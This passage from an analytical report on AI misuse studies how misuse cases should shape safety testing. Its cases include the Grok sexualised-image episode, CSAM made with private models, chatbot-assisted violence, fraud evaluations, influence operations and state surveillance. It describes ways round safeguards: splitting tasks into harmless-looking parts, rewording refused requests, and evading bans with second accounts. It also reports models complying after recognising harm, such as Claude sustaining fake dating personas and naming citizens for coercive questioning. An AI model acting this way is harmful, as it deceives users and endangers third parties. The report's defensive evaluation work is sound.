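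Better detection can make misuse appear to rise. If a company catches five of 100 active experts one year and improves its methods to catch ten the next, the number in its records doubles even though the same 100 are active. Improved detection may also have affected the results of Guru and colleagues, who rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second. They acknowledge this possibility, but they also saw more users asking for help with working inside networks those users had already entered.

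The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Someone who asked for malware once and gave up would probably not be included. Anthropic has since extended its detection systems to look for the behaviour that received high risk scores, so a future dataset may contain more high-risk accounts even if attackers behave as they did before.

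Counting accounts can also overstate or understate the number of attackers. One operator in Anthropic's September report rotated through 29 accounts, while a single reseller's account served more than a dozen customers.

Adjusting for detection rates can't account for people who never use a hosted model. If another 100 experts in the example run open-weight models on their own computers, experts make up 17% of all attackers, but the company's records stay the same. One weapons researcher in the September report ran a private model alongside Claude, and Anthropic presumably learned of the private model only because the researcher also used Claude. Someone who used only a private model might appear in a police file after an arrest, or in a survey if the victims noticed, but not in any developer's report.

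## Sexual images, harassment and violence by individuals

One person can make fake sexual images, harass someone or commit violence without a laboratory, a large budget or a team. The evidence mostly supports assuming a casual user for fake sexual images of adults and classmates. That assumption fits child sexual abuse material less well, because organised offenders who run their own models are an important source. For violence, the label "casual" is misleading, because a person with no skill at getting past safeguards may still be determined to kill.

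### The Grok episode of January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI also owns. Users could ask the account to alter photos. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

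They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, each estimated how many of these were sexual. TechSpot reported a third figure, from the researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Who counted | What they examined | Share that was sexual | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from January 1 to 7; two AI models sorted them and people checked a selection | At least 41%, counting only women | 1.8 million in nine days |
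| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days | About 65%, counting men, women and children | Just over 3 million |
| Genevieve Oh | Images from 24 hours | 85% | None given |

The results differ partly because they rest on different definitions. The Center's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would cover Musk's picture of himself, so three million images does not mean three million victims. Even the lowest estimate is still very large compared with the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted at its peak in 2023.

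Nothing in these reports suggests that the users needed a jailbreak. They publicly asked for the pictures in plain language, and Grok produced them. A tester with a short list of plain requests could have found the problem before release. By January 3, Grok's account had posted about "lapses in safeguards", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026).

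Refusals would have prevented most of this harm. Suppose each of the 1.8 million images came from one request, and Grok had refused 98% of requests, like the hypothetical model in the earlier example of the pupils. If nobody had asked twice, Grok would have posted 36,000 images. If everyone had tried up to five times, it would have posted about 173,000, which is less than a tenth of the actual number.

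X restricted the feature in stages. On January 8 it limited image generation to people who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell significantly. Futurism pointed out that paying users could still get Grok to undress people, so the fall did not come from Grok refusing requests. The fall is consistent with most of these users being casual and put off by a small cost. But the price may not explain all of it, because paying also makes users easier to identify and the public outcry may have discouraged some people.

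About a week later, X barred users from making images of real people in revealing clothing through Grok's account. The rule applied to paid and unpaid users in every jurisdiction, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The account then produced few bikini pictures but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The app reportedly continued to undress real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

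Outsiders could count the images on X only because Grok's account posted them publicly. They can't count those made in the app, so part of the fall on X may reflect users moving to the app. A tester who checked only the X account after mid-January might have concluded that xAI had fixed the problem.

### Surveys of teenagers and cases in schools

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) cites British research in which 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. The share who make them may be much lower, since one pupil who shows a picture around a class of 30 could account for 29 positive answers. The Internet Watch Foundation also cites a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the child protection network ECPAT, in which at least 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned images of them into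 sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, that was one child in 25.

In most of the school cases, the offenders used ordinary tools and knew their victims personally. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and 11 boys had made the images or passed them on. A Romanian student made fake nudes of 11 classmates.

The South Korean cases of 2024 were more organised. Coordinated networks on the messaging service Telegram circulated thousands of images of people from more than 200 schools, universities and the military. Most of the people police arrested were teenagers, but their age does not prove that each acted alone on a whim, because somebody had to run the networks.

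British children can report sexual images of themselves to the service Report Remove. It received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. By the end of June, the service had acted on 268 reports of material that was confirmed to be abuse imagery and was probably fake, according to ESCB.

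None of these figures shows how many times a refused pupil typically tries again, which strongly affects how many pupils eventually get a picture. Only the companies that receive the requests can count these retries.

### Nudify apps and the European ban

A nudify app turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The developer finds a suitable image model, adapts it, and builds a website or program around it. Like the jailbreak seller in the earlier example, the developer does the skilled work once for all customers, and the user only uploads a photo. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that single applications can now do what used to take several tools and some technical expertise.

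The pupil who uses such an app ranks lowest on every scale in an attacker profile, but can get more from it than a casual user can get from a well-protected chatbot, because the app is designed to undress people and doesn't refuse. Even if every major developer's image generator refused every plain request in a test, the pupil could still use the app.

Some customers of nudifying apps are extortionists. Girls have told the Internet Watch Foundation that extortionists used AI to make nude images of them, and that they were terrified their parents or friends would see the pictures. In 2024 the Foundation found a manual of more than 210 pages for people who blackmail children, which recommended nudifying technology. These offenders spend far more time on each victim than a pupil does, but the app produces the same kind of picture for both.

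Fake images also harm girls who never appear in one. The Children's Commissioner for England found that some girls were posting less online to protect themselves, and compared this with the way girls avoid walking home alone at night.

Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned these tools. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published in July that amends the EU's AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* describes it as three new provisions in Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) summarises what the negotiators agreed in May. It covers:

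- offering an AI system in the EU for the purpose of making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material
- offering an AI system there without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use
- deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system for more than personal, non-professional activity

The rule about purpose targets nudify apps, while the rule about safety measures could also apply to a general product such as Grok. A company would struggle to call its measures reasonable if users could get round them just by asking. A pupil who makes a picture at home is presumably not a deployer, so pupils remain a matter for schools and national criminal law.

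Targeting suppliers makes sense if most users are casual, because few of them could build a replacement. But suppliers can move to other jurisdictions. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that people develop and sell these tools across borders, and that the tools will keep harming children everywhere as long as they are legal and accessible in any jurisdiction. The ban is only a few days old, so there is no evidence yet on whether it reduces the number of images.

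### Child sexual abuse material

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images, not counting videos, in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

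These figures are probably too low. The hotline's analysts record a file as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they may count the most realistic fakes as photographs. They also cannot see what offenders keep on their own computers or exchange in encrypted messages.

The material comes from at least two groups, one of which is casual users of ordinary products, as the Grok episode showed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 in 11 days. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

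That is more than twice as many as the hotline assessed in a year, but the Center's count included pictures of children in swimwear, many of which might not meet the hotline's legal standard. In January 2026 someone shared 16 images on a hidden forum and claimed to have made them with Grok. Three met the threshold for illegal material in the UK, all in the least severe category. The hotline could not verify that they came from Grok.

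Organised offenders, by contrast, tend to modify open-weight models and run them privately. The Internet Watch Foundation calls such models these offenders' tool of choice. On one forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 customised models, some of which imitated known victims. One offender had shared models of 128 victims. Of the AI videos the foundation assessed in 2025, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. A link between private models and this severity is likely, but unproven because the foundation does not break the videos down by the tool that produced them.

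These forums also have less skilled members, who download what others have made. Popular threads where members share models have had tens of thousands of views. Some offenders sell finished images instead. One of them, Hugh Nelson, turned ordinary photos of real children into abuse images, and a British court convicted him in 2024. His buyers needed no technical skill. As with nudify apps, far fewer people may be able to modify a model than benefit from it.

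Tests of hosted products miss most of this activity, because an offender with a private model is unaffected even if a hosted image generator refuses every request for abuse material. A tester would need to check whether a modified open-weight model can produce such material, and whether leaving certain images out of its training data prevents that.

Monitoring seems to keep some offenders away from hosted products, even ones that might have given them what they wanted, and an attack success rate doesn't capture this protection. Members of some forums advise each other not to use hosted models such as Grok because they worry about surveillance and stored data that could identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries. Casual users of Grok, who posted their requests in public, evidently did not share this fear.

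Tests that look only for images also miss the help that chatbots give in text. The Internet Watch Foundation found offenders discussing how hosted chatbots had helped them set up image models on their own computers. The offenders had concealed the models' purpose, and a request for help installing software looks the same whoever sends it. Refusing all such requests would block many legitimate users.

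Testing for this harm is also legally difficult. Creating child sexual abuse images is a crime in the UK even when they are entirely artificial, so a tester cannot ask a model for them and count the results. The British government is introducing a way for designated bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models before release.

### Written harassment

Anyone who can type can write a threat or an insult, so refusing to write one abusive message prevents very little. Refusal prevents more when someone asks for 500 different messages, because few people would write that many by hand. Varied text also escapes the fingerprint matching that platforms use to detect copied images. Experts in workshops held by Kelley and colleagues thought that generative AI mainly increased the scale and speed of harmful content and lowered the skill needed to produce it.

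A test for harassment should measure both whether the model ever writes a usable message and how many a harasser can get in an hour. It should account for both impulsive and persistent attackers. Someone who is angry for an evening will probably stop after a refusal or two, but a stalker fixated on one person may keep rewording the request for weeks.

### Attacks by people who used chatbots

In January 2025 a man set off an explosive device in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. According to press coverage cited by Brown and colleagues, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He did not ask directly how to build a bomb, and Brown and colleagues mention no refusal or jailbreak. A web search would probably have answered his questions, so ChatGPT may only have saved him time.

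Brown and colleagues treat the case as misuse in which someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. That description fits his questions, but it doesn't prove that he meant to get around the safeguards. He may just have asked what he wanted to know. Hunters and tourists ask similar things, and a model that refused all such questions would inconvenience many people without stopping someone who could look up the answers.

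Three months later, a gunman carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University. FeedBagel's *Tumbler Ridge Shooting Suspect Described Gun Violence to ChatGPT Before Attack* summarises a lawsuit by the widow of a man killed there. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused plan the attack in conversations about weapons and tactics. If she is right, he got answers to fairly direct questions, but her allegation does not establish what ChatGPT told him or whether a search engine would have been as useful.

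On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at a school, and then herself (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI's automated review had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for extensive activity describing gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) recounts that staff debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and banned the account without reporting it.

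She also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). She was therefore persistent enough to get round a ban, although none of these reports describes a jailbreak. On her first account, she had described violence openly enough for software to detect it. She would rank near the bottom in skill at getting past safeguards, with the pupils who want fake nudes.

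ChatGPT's contribution is less clear. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports that she was said to have used it for tactics. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes one of its replies as "You can still be twisted". If that reply is typical, ChatGPT gave her encouragement, which a page of search results would not do. Tests of uplift that score only the accuracy of technical answers would not detect such encouragement.

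The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. Its attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without the full history, outsiders cannot tell how much of the advice was new to her or how often ChatGPT refused.

### Recognising a dangerous user

Refusals are less effective against violence than against fake sexual images. A pupil refused by an image generator often never gets the picture made, but someone whose question about ammunition is refused can look up the answer elsewhere. However, the chatbot's developer may have months of that user's messages, which together can reveal an intention that no single question does.

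British Columbia says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Whether it would have depends on what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting them (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

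OpenAI had already changed its policy by then. In February it said that under the new rules it would have passed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). This is weak evidence that the rules will catch the next attacker, just as blocking one known jailbreak is weak evidence that a system will block others.

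The old requirement of an imminent risk was poorly suited to planned violence. In the terrorism records that Zhang used, half of the plots with usable dates took more than three months to prepare. A company that waits until an attack is imminent may miss the period when police have the most time to act.

The drawback of a lower threshold is that most of the people reported may be harmless, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each attacker flagged. If human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismiss one of the nine attackers, the police receive reports on eight attackers and about 100 other people. Those other people might have been writing a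 crime novel or describing a violent fantasy they would never act on.

Eight real warnings among 108 may well be worth having, since each could save several lives. The police can also check whether a person owns guns or has a history of violence, which the company usually can't. But if reviewers dismissed only 90% of the false alarms, the police would receive about 1,000 false reports along with the same eight real ones, and would have much less time for each. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expected it to lead to a police visit. Kitson describes the debate after Tumbler Ridge as one between the responsibility to report threats and the duty to protect users' confidentiality.

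Developers can measure this trade-off in their own systems. Testers could write long conversations based on known cases and mix them with conversations in the style of novelists, gamers and people in distress. The developer would then count how many of each kind its software flags and how many its reviewers would report. Because the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account, testers should also return under new names after a ban, while the developer times how long its staff take to notice.

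## Fraud, influence operations and surveillance

Organised groups and governments are behind many of the fraud, propaganda and surveillance cases that AI companies report, but they are not necessarily skilled with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran four kinds of fraud at once and kept records of its workers' debts and fines. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate and write messages, as an office worker might. On Zhang's scales, the network was well organised but had the lowest level of technical sophistication.

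A fake-news operator in Bangladesh had the opposite profile. This person worked alone but wrote software that sent requests to Claude in fixed batches and queued the resulting videos for upload. The operator therefore rates level 3 for technical sophistication and level 1 for organisation. Calling either attacker "sophisticated" would hide this difference, and a test designed for one would not suit the other.

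### The UK fraud evaluation

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether an attacker's apparent sophistication changes how much help a model gives. It tested 14 language models with requests about romance scams, identity theft and CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer money.

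Each conversation followed a crime through six stages: planning, researching the target, creating false identities or documents, deceiving the target, avoiding detection and reaching more victims. Each stage had an opening request and a follow-up, for a total of 12 requests. Police and policy experts checked that the requests matched real crimes.

Mai and colleagues wrote each scenario for three types of attacker: a lone criminal with little technical skill, a lone criminal who knows programming or security, and an organised technical group. They also wrote two versions of every conversation, one that stated the criminal purpose openly and one that made the same requests sound legitimate. Some conversations added a simple jailbreak to the model's standing instructions. In total there were 1,674 conversations and 20,088 evaluations.

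Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each response from 1 to 6 on two scales, actionability and information access. For actionability, 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, 3 is a draft that needs work, 4 is material ready for immediate use, and 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out tasks. Information access compares the response with what experts thought a web search would find, and a 2 means the response is no better than basic search results.

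For actionability, 88.5% of responses scored two or below, and 5.6% scored four or above. For information access, 67.5% scored two or below. Two of the models were "uncensored" open-weight models, retrained to remove their refusals. These gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of responses, or nearly three of the 12 responses in an average conversation. One of the two models wrote backstories for fake dating profiles while advising the user to be honest and not invent a persona.

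The 88.5% figure combines two quite different kinds of attacker, because the attacker announced the crime in half of the conversations and concealed it in the other half. Mai and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influences on the scores. The table shows the gap between the largest and smallest effect for each influence.

| What varied | Gap for actionability | Gap for information access |
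|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.82 | 2.98 |
| Openly criminal or apparently legitimate purpose | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 1.01 |
| Type of attacker | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Jailbreak in the standing instructions | 0.03 | 0.04 |

These gaps are in log-odds, not points on the six-point scale. On its own, a gap of 0.35 multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.4, and a gap of 2.86 multiplies them by about 17. Making the requests sound legitimate raised actionability by an average of 0.86 points and information access by an average of 1.20 points. Both versions split the crime into the same 12 steps, so this comparison measures the effect of the stated purpose, not of the splitting.

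The stated purpose mattered most for identity theft, which involved more technical requests. Actionability averaged 1.17 when the purpose was openly criminal and 1.89 when it sounded legitimate. The difference was smaller for romance scams and CEO fraud, where harmful requests look more like ordinary writing tasks.

### Why the attacker's type made so little difference

Mai and colleagues conclude that models respond mainly to what someone asks for and not to the person's technical sophistication. That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but it doesn't show that organised criminals get no more from a model than amateurs do. The study represented the organised group only through the wording of the prompts. Nobody reworded a refused request, switched models or passed the task to a colleague. The conversations were long, but this was still a naive test because the requests were fixed in advance.

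Repeating a refused request might have helped. One model refused a request in one run because the conversation pointed to malicious intent, but gave technical details for the same request in another. Real groups can also choose their model, and the choice of model had the strongest influence on actionability. A scam company needs only one employee who can install an uncensored model for everyone else to use.

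The evaluation has other limits. Its newest models date from 2025, and Mai and colleagues expect that more skilled jailbreaking would get more help. They had experts judge what a web search would find instead of giving people a search engine, so they did not measure uplift directly. GPT-4.1 agreed with human graders on actionability somewhat less than the humans agreed with each other.

The evaluation also covered only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses images and video. A low score for text does not show how easily the same criminal could clone a relative's voice. Scam experts in workshops held by Kelley and colleagues thought that deepfakes made scams significantly more convincing, but their view is not a measurement of how many more people fall for them. Voice cloning would need a separate test in which listeners try to recognise cloned voices, using callers who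 vary in skill and in how much source audio they have.

### Scam compounds

Many online scams come from compounds in Southeast Asia where large numbers of people work in shifts or teams under managers. In April 2026 the Thai military gave journalists a tour of one on the border with Cambodia, the O'Smach Resort. Wu (2026) reports in *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* that 10,000 people had worked there and that the area covered about 197 acres (80 hectares). Journalists also looked through scam scripts, which let a worker run a scam without much skill or any AI.

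AI seems to have made scams easier to run without changing them much, at least in the cases OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that translated and wrote short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a highly centralised scheme that sent job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole, promising high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a different network in Cambodia was trying to make its existing work more efficient and free of errors.

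Fluent messages are a change from the implausible emails that Herley studied. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that scammers used ChatGPT for messages that might be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. The change would make sense if replies now take less work to handle, but scammers may just want to reach people whose language they don't speak.

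The scam network that OpenAI banned in 2026 probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its staff posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police. They also generated images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that the network might have interacted with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses.

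Some of the people typing may have been victims too. They discussed escape attempts, detention and people forced to work in scams, and managers recorded salary deductions and loan repayments. A worker who owes the compound money may keep trying after a refusal, even if they care little about the scam. A tester who imitates a casual user would miss this persistence.

Refusal is a weak defence against much of this activity because requests such as translating a friendly message look innocent. Links between accounts and information from other companies may be more revealing. OpenAI began its Poipet investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, where the scammers talked to their targets.

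Individuals still matter despite the growth of scam compounds. Experts in workshops held by Kelley and colleagues saw organised crime running more of the scams, but also expected AI to bring in people who had never committed fraud. Tests of AI-enabled fraud therefore need to cover both a casual user and an organised group whose members have little skill with AI.

### Dating apps with AI personas

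One recent case involved much more than translation. Anthropic reports that a China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person.

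Software appeals to scammers because using it to court each additional person costs much less than paying a worker. Experts in the workshops held by Kelley and colleagues had described how one scammer could oversee chatbots that wrote to many people at once.

The studio still needed human workers. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom it paid to send messages, hold live video calls and follow users on social media. These workers made the service look authentic. A smaller model suggested replies for them to send, and a third company's model edited profile pictures. The need for real people on live video suggests that AI had not yet replaced them in that role, at least at this studio.

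The operation did not need a jailbreak. Its standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress. Users were paying for in-app coins to keep talking to people who did not exist, but no single exchange showed this.

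Asking a model to write a scam message would not detect a service like this. A tester could instead set up a sham dating company and see whether the developer's staff notice the deception from the company's instructions, many accounts and pattern of use. This would take software skills and several months, but no particular skill at jailbreaking.

### What influence operations produced and whom they reached

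An influence operation tries to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic rates these operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category 1 means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider distribution. The table lists the nine operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Operation | Work done with Claude | Breakout category |
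|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysian politics | Voter targeting and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Media linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of an activist and networks of accounts | 2 |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
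| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | 3 |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Reports, draft UN testimony and material on officials | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 |
| Russian state media | Articles and broadcast copy | None given |

Producing more content did not reliably bring a larger audience. The French agency published in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on its stories, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic used a radio station that already had listeners. Russian state media also had an audience, although one of the matching posts Anthropic found had only about 2,000 views.

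The categories measure distribution, not persuasion. The Bangladeshi operation got a 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, even though Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Early bans may have kept some operations small. The reach of the Emirati campaign is unclear. Anthropic says in its summary that someone delivered ghost-written testimony at a UN Human Rights Council session, but says in its case study that it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

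An operation that reaches few people can still seriously harm them. The Iranian opposition operation had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then hold conversations in his name with his contacts in Iran. It also compiled profiles that included people's arrest histories. The operation would look minor if judged by public reach, but it could endanger the people it profiled.

### OpenAI's two high-impact cases

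In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that did reach the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that they were the first the company had rated high-impact. OpenAI rated the Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", 4 out of 6 and the Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", 5 out of 6.

The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation* (2026) adds that the Russian operators impersonated government officials, planted false stories in legitimate media and tricked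 schools into holding events that the operators could use for propaganda.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny notes that, in most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. They did use it for fake leaked documents, but local employees produced much of the research centre's published work. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

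The campaign with the higher rating therefore depended heavily on recruitment, deception and access to the media. If ChatGPT had refused to write any propaganda, the operators would have lost only part of what they used it for. Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators' own claims, and they had a reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

Distribution is also easier to measure than changes in opinion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but says their effect on public opinion is still in question. The election experts Kelley and colleagues consulted expected AI to have only a modest effect, because the internet was already full of false and misleading material. They met before the models of 2026 existed, so they may have underestimated what a small team can now do.

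### How operators responded to refusals

Many requests made in influence operations would be legitimate if someone else made them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. An American campaigner might ask for the same comments and sincerely believe them. A model could refuse both requests, but it could tell them apart only with information about the accounts.

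Refusals had some effect when a request was plainly harmful. In the Central African case, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants to provoke security forces into acting against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude recognised a document as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording to keep building the same system. Claude also warned a Russian state-media worker that some claims were unverified, but the worker told it to remove the warnings.

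An attack success rate does not always show what these refusals achieved. A rewritten article that no longer accuses a named person of terrorism may do less harm than the one the operator first wanted, but a grader could count both as successes. Testers should therefore compare the final result with the original request. They should also let the simulated attacker use a second model, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.

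### Surveillance by Chinese security offices and contractors

State agencies have staff, money, legal powers and access to records, so they can do harm with AI without much technical skill. Anthropic describes three linked surveillance cases in China that involved a municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. All three tried to monitor people the authorities considered troublemakers.

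The level of automation differed. The student typed prompts, while the cyber police unit used Claude to query a government database and produce daily reports. The security bureau produced daily briefings on overseas dissidents and asked for the route and other details of a planned protest march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual that let other staff use the same method.

Claude refused one request for a weekly surveillance report, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. A single-message test would have recorded only the refusal. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

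Two other operations used AI in place of specialist staff. One operator prepared files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures, work that would otherwise have required a team of analysts. Another, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants among people in Syria with possible access to Uyghur armed groups. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. It declined several of the most serious requests, including for help with covert interrogation, but the operator could still carry on conversations that would otherwise have required an interpreter.

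Like other company records, these cases leave out whatever the same agencies do with other models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic thought a contractor probably ran one of the operations but had only low confidence that a contractor ran the Syrian one, so it is not always clear which part of the state, if any, was using the model.

### Iranian units and divided requests

Two linked Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts to work on a shared system for tracking people. One unit, part of an organisation that claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit built software, including a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected users' identities from social networks.

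Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but often helped with the software. A request for a database or a browser extension may not reveal what the finished system is for. Anthropic found the same weakness in a separate case, in which an operator built tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller tasks across sessions.

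Dividing the work into parts that each look ordinary can help an attacker a great deal. Suppose a surveillance program has ten parts, and a model agrees to an openly malicious request for any one of them 10% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all ten on the first try is one in ten billion. If each part looks ordinary and the model agrees 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%. The attacker could also ask again for a refused part or write it by hand.

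The same method makes extra work for an attacker, who must plan the parts and put them together. An agency with a programmer can do this, though a casual user may not be able to. Testers should therefore give someone with ordinary programming skills a complete project and several weeks, then check whether the finished system works. They would learn little about this attacker by counting refusals of individual requests.

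### The consultant who built Mali's interception platform

A single person can also supply technical skill to a much larger organisation. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards.

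Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. At the consultant's request, the software skipped that check when producing an intelligence file on a phone number. Claude helped design and build the system, but other models running on the agency's own computers wrote the individual files.

The consultant would be at the lowest level of organisation on Zhang's scale, and the intelligence service would be near the top. Neither rating alone describes the danger, because the consultant had no use for intercepted calls without a client, and the service needed someone to build the platform. An attacker profile for surveillance should therefore describe both the person using the model and whoever will use the result.

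Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's engineering help but did not affect the platform already in use. For a project like this, how quickly a developer recognises the customer's purpose matters more than whether it eventually does. A tester could measure this speed by building a harmless imitation of such a platform and recording how much of it works before anyone intervenes.

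## Cyberattacks

Breaking into dozens of organisations used to take unusual skill or a team. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that AI has largely removed this requirement, and that state-sponsored hackers and criminals now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. If that is right, testers are wrong to grade cyber attackers by skill.

The evidence suggests that one person with some technical skill can now use AI to run a campaign that used to take a team, at least against poorly defended targets. Complete beginners still seem to gain little from it, and the most automated attacks so far have left plenty of traces.

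### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

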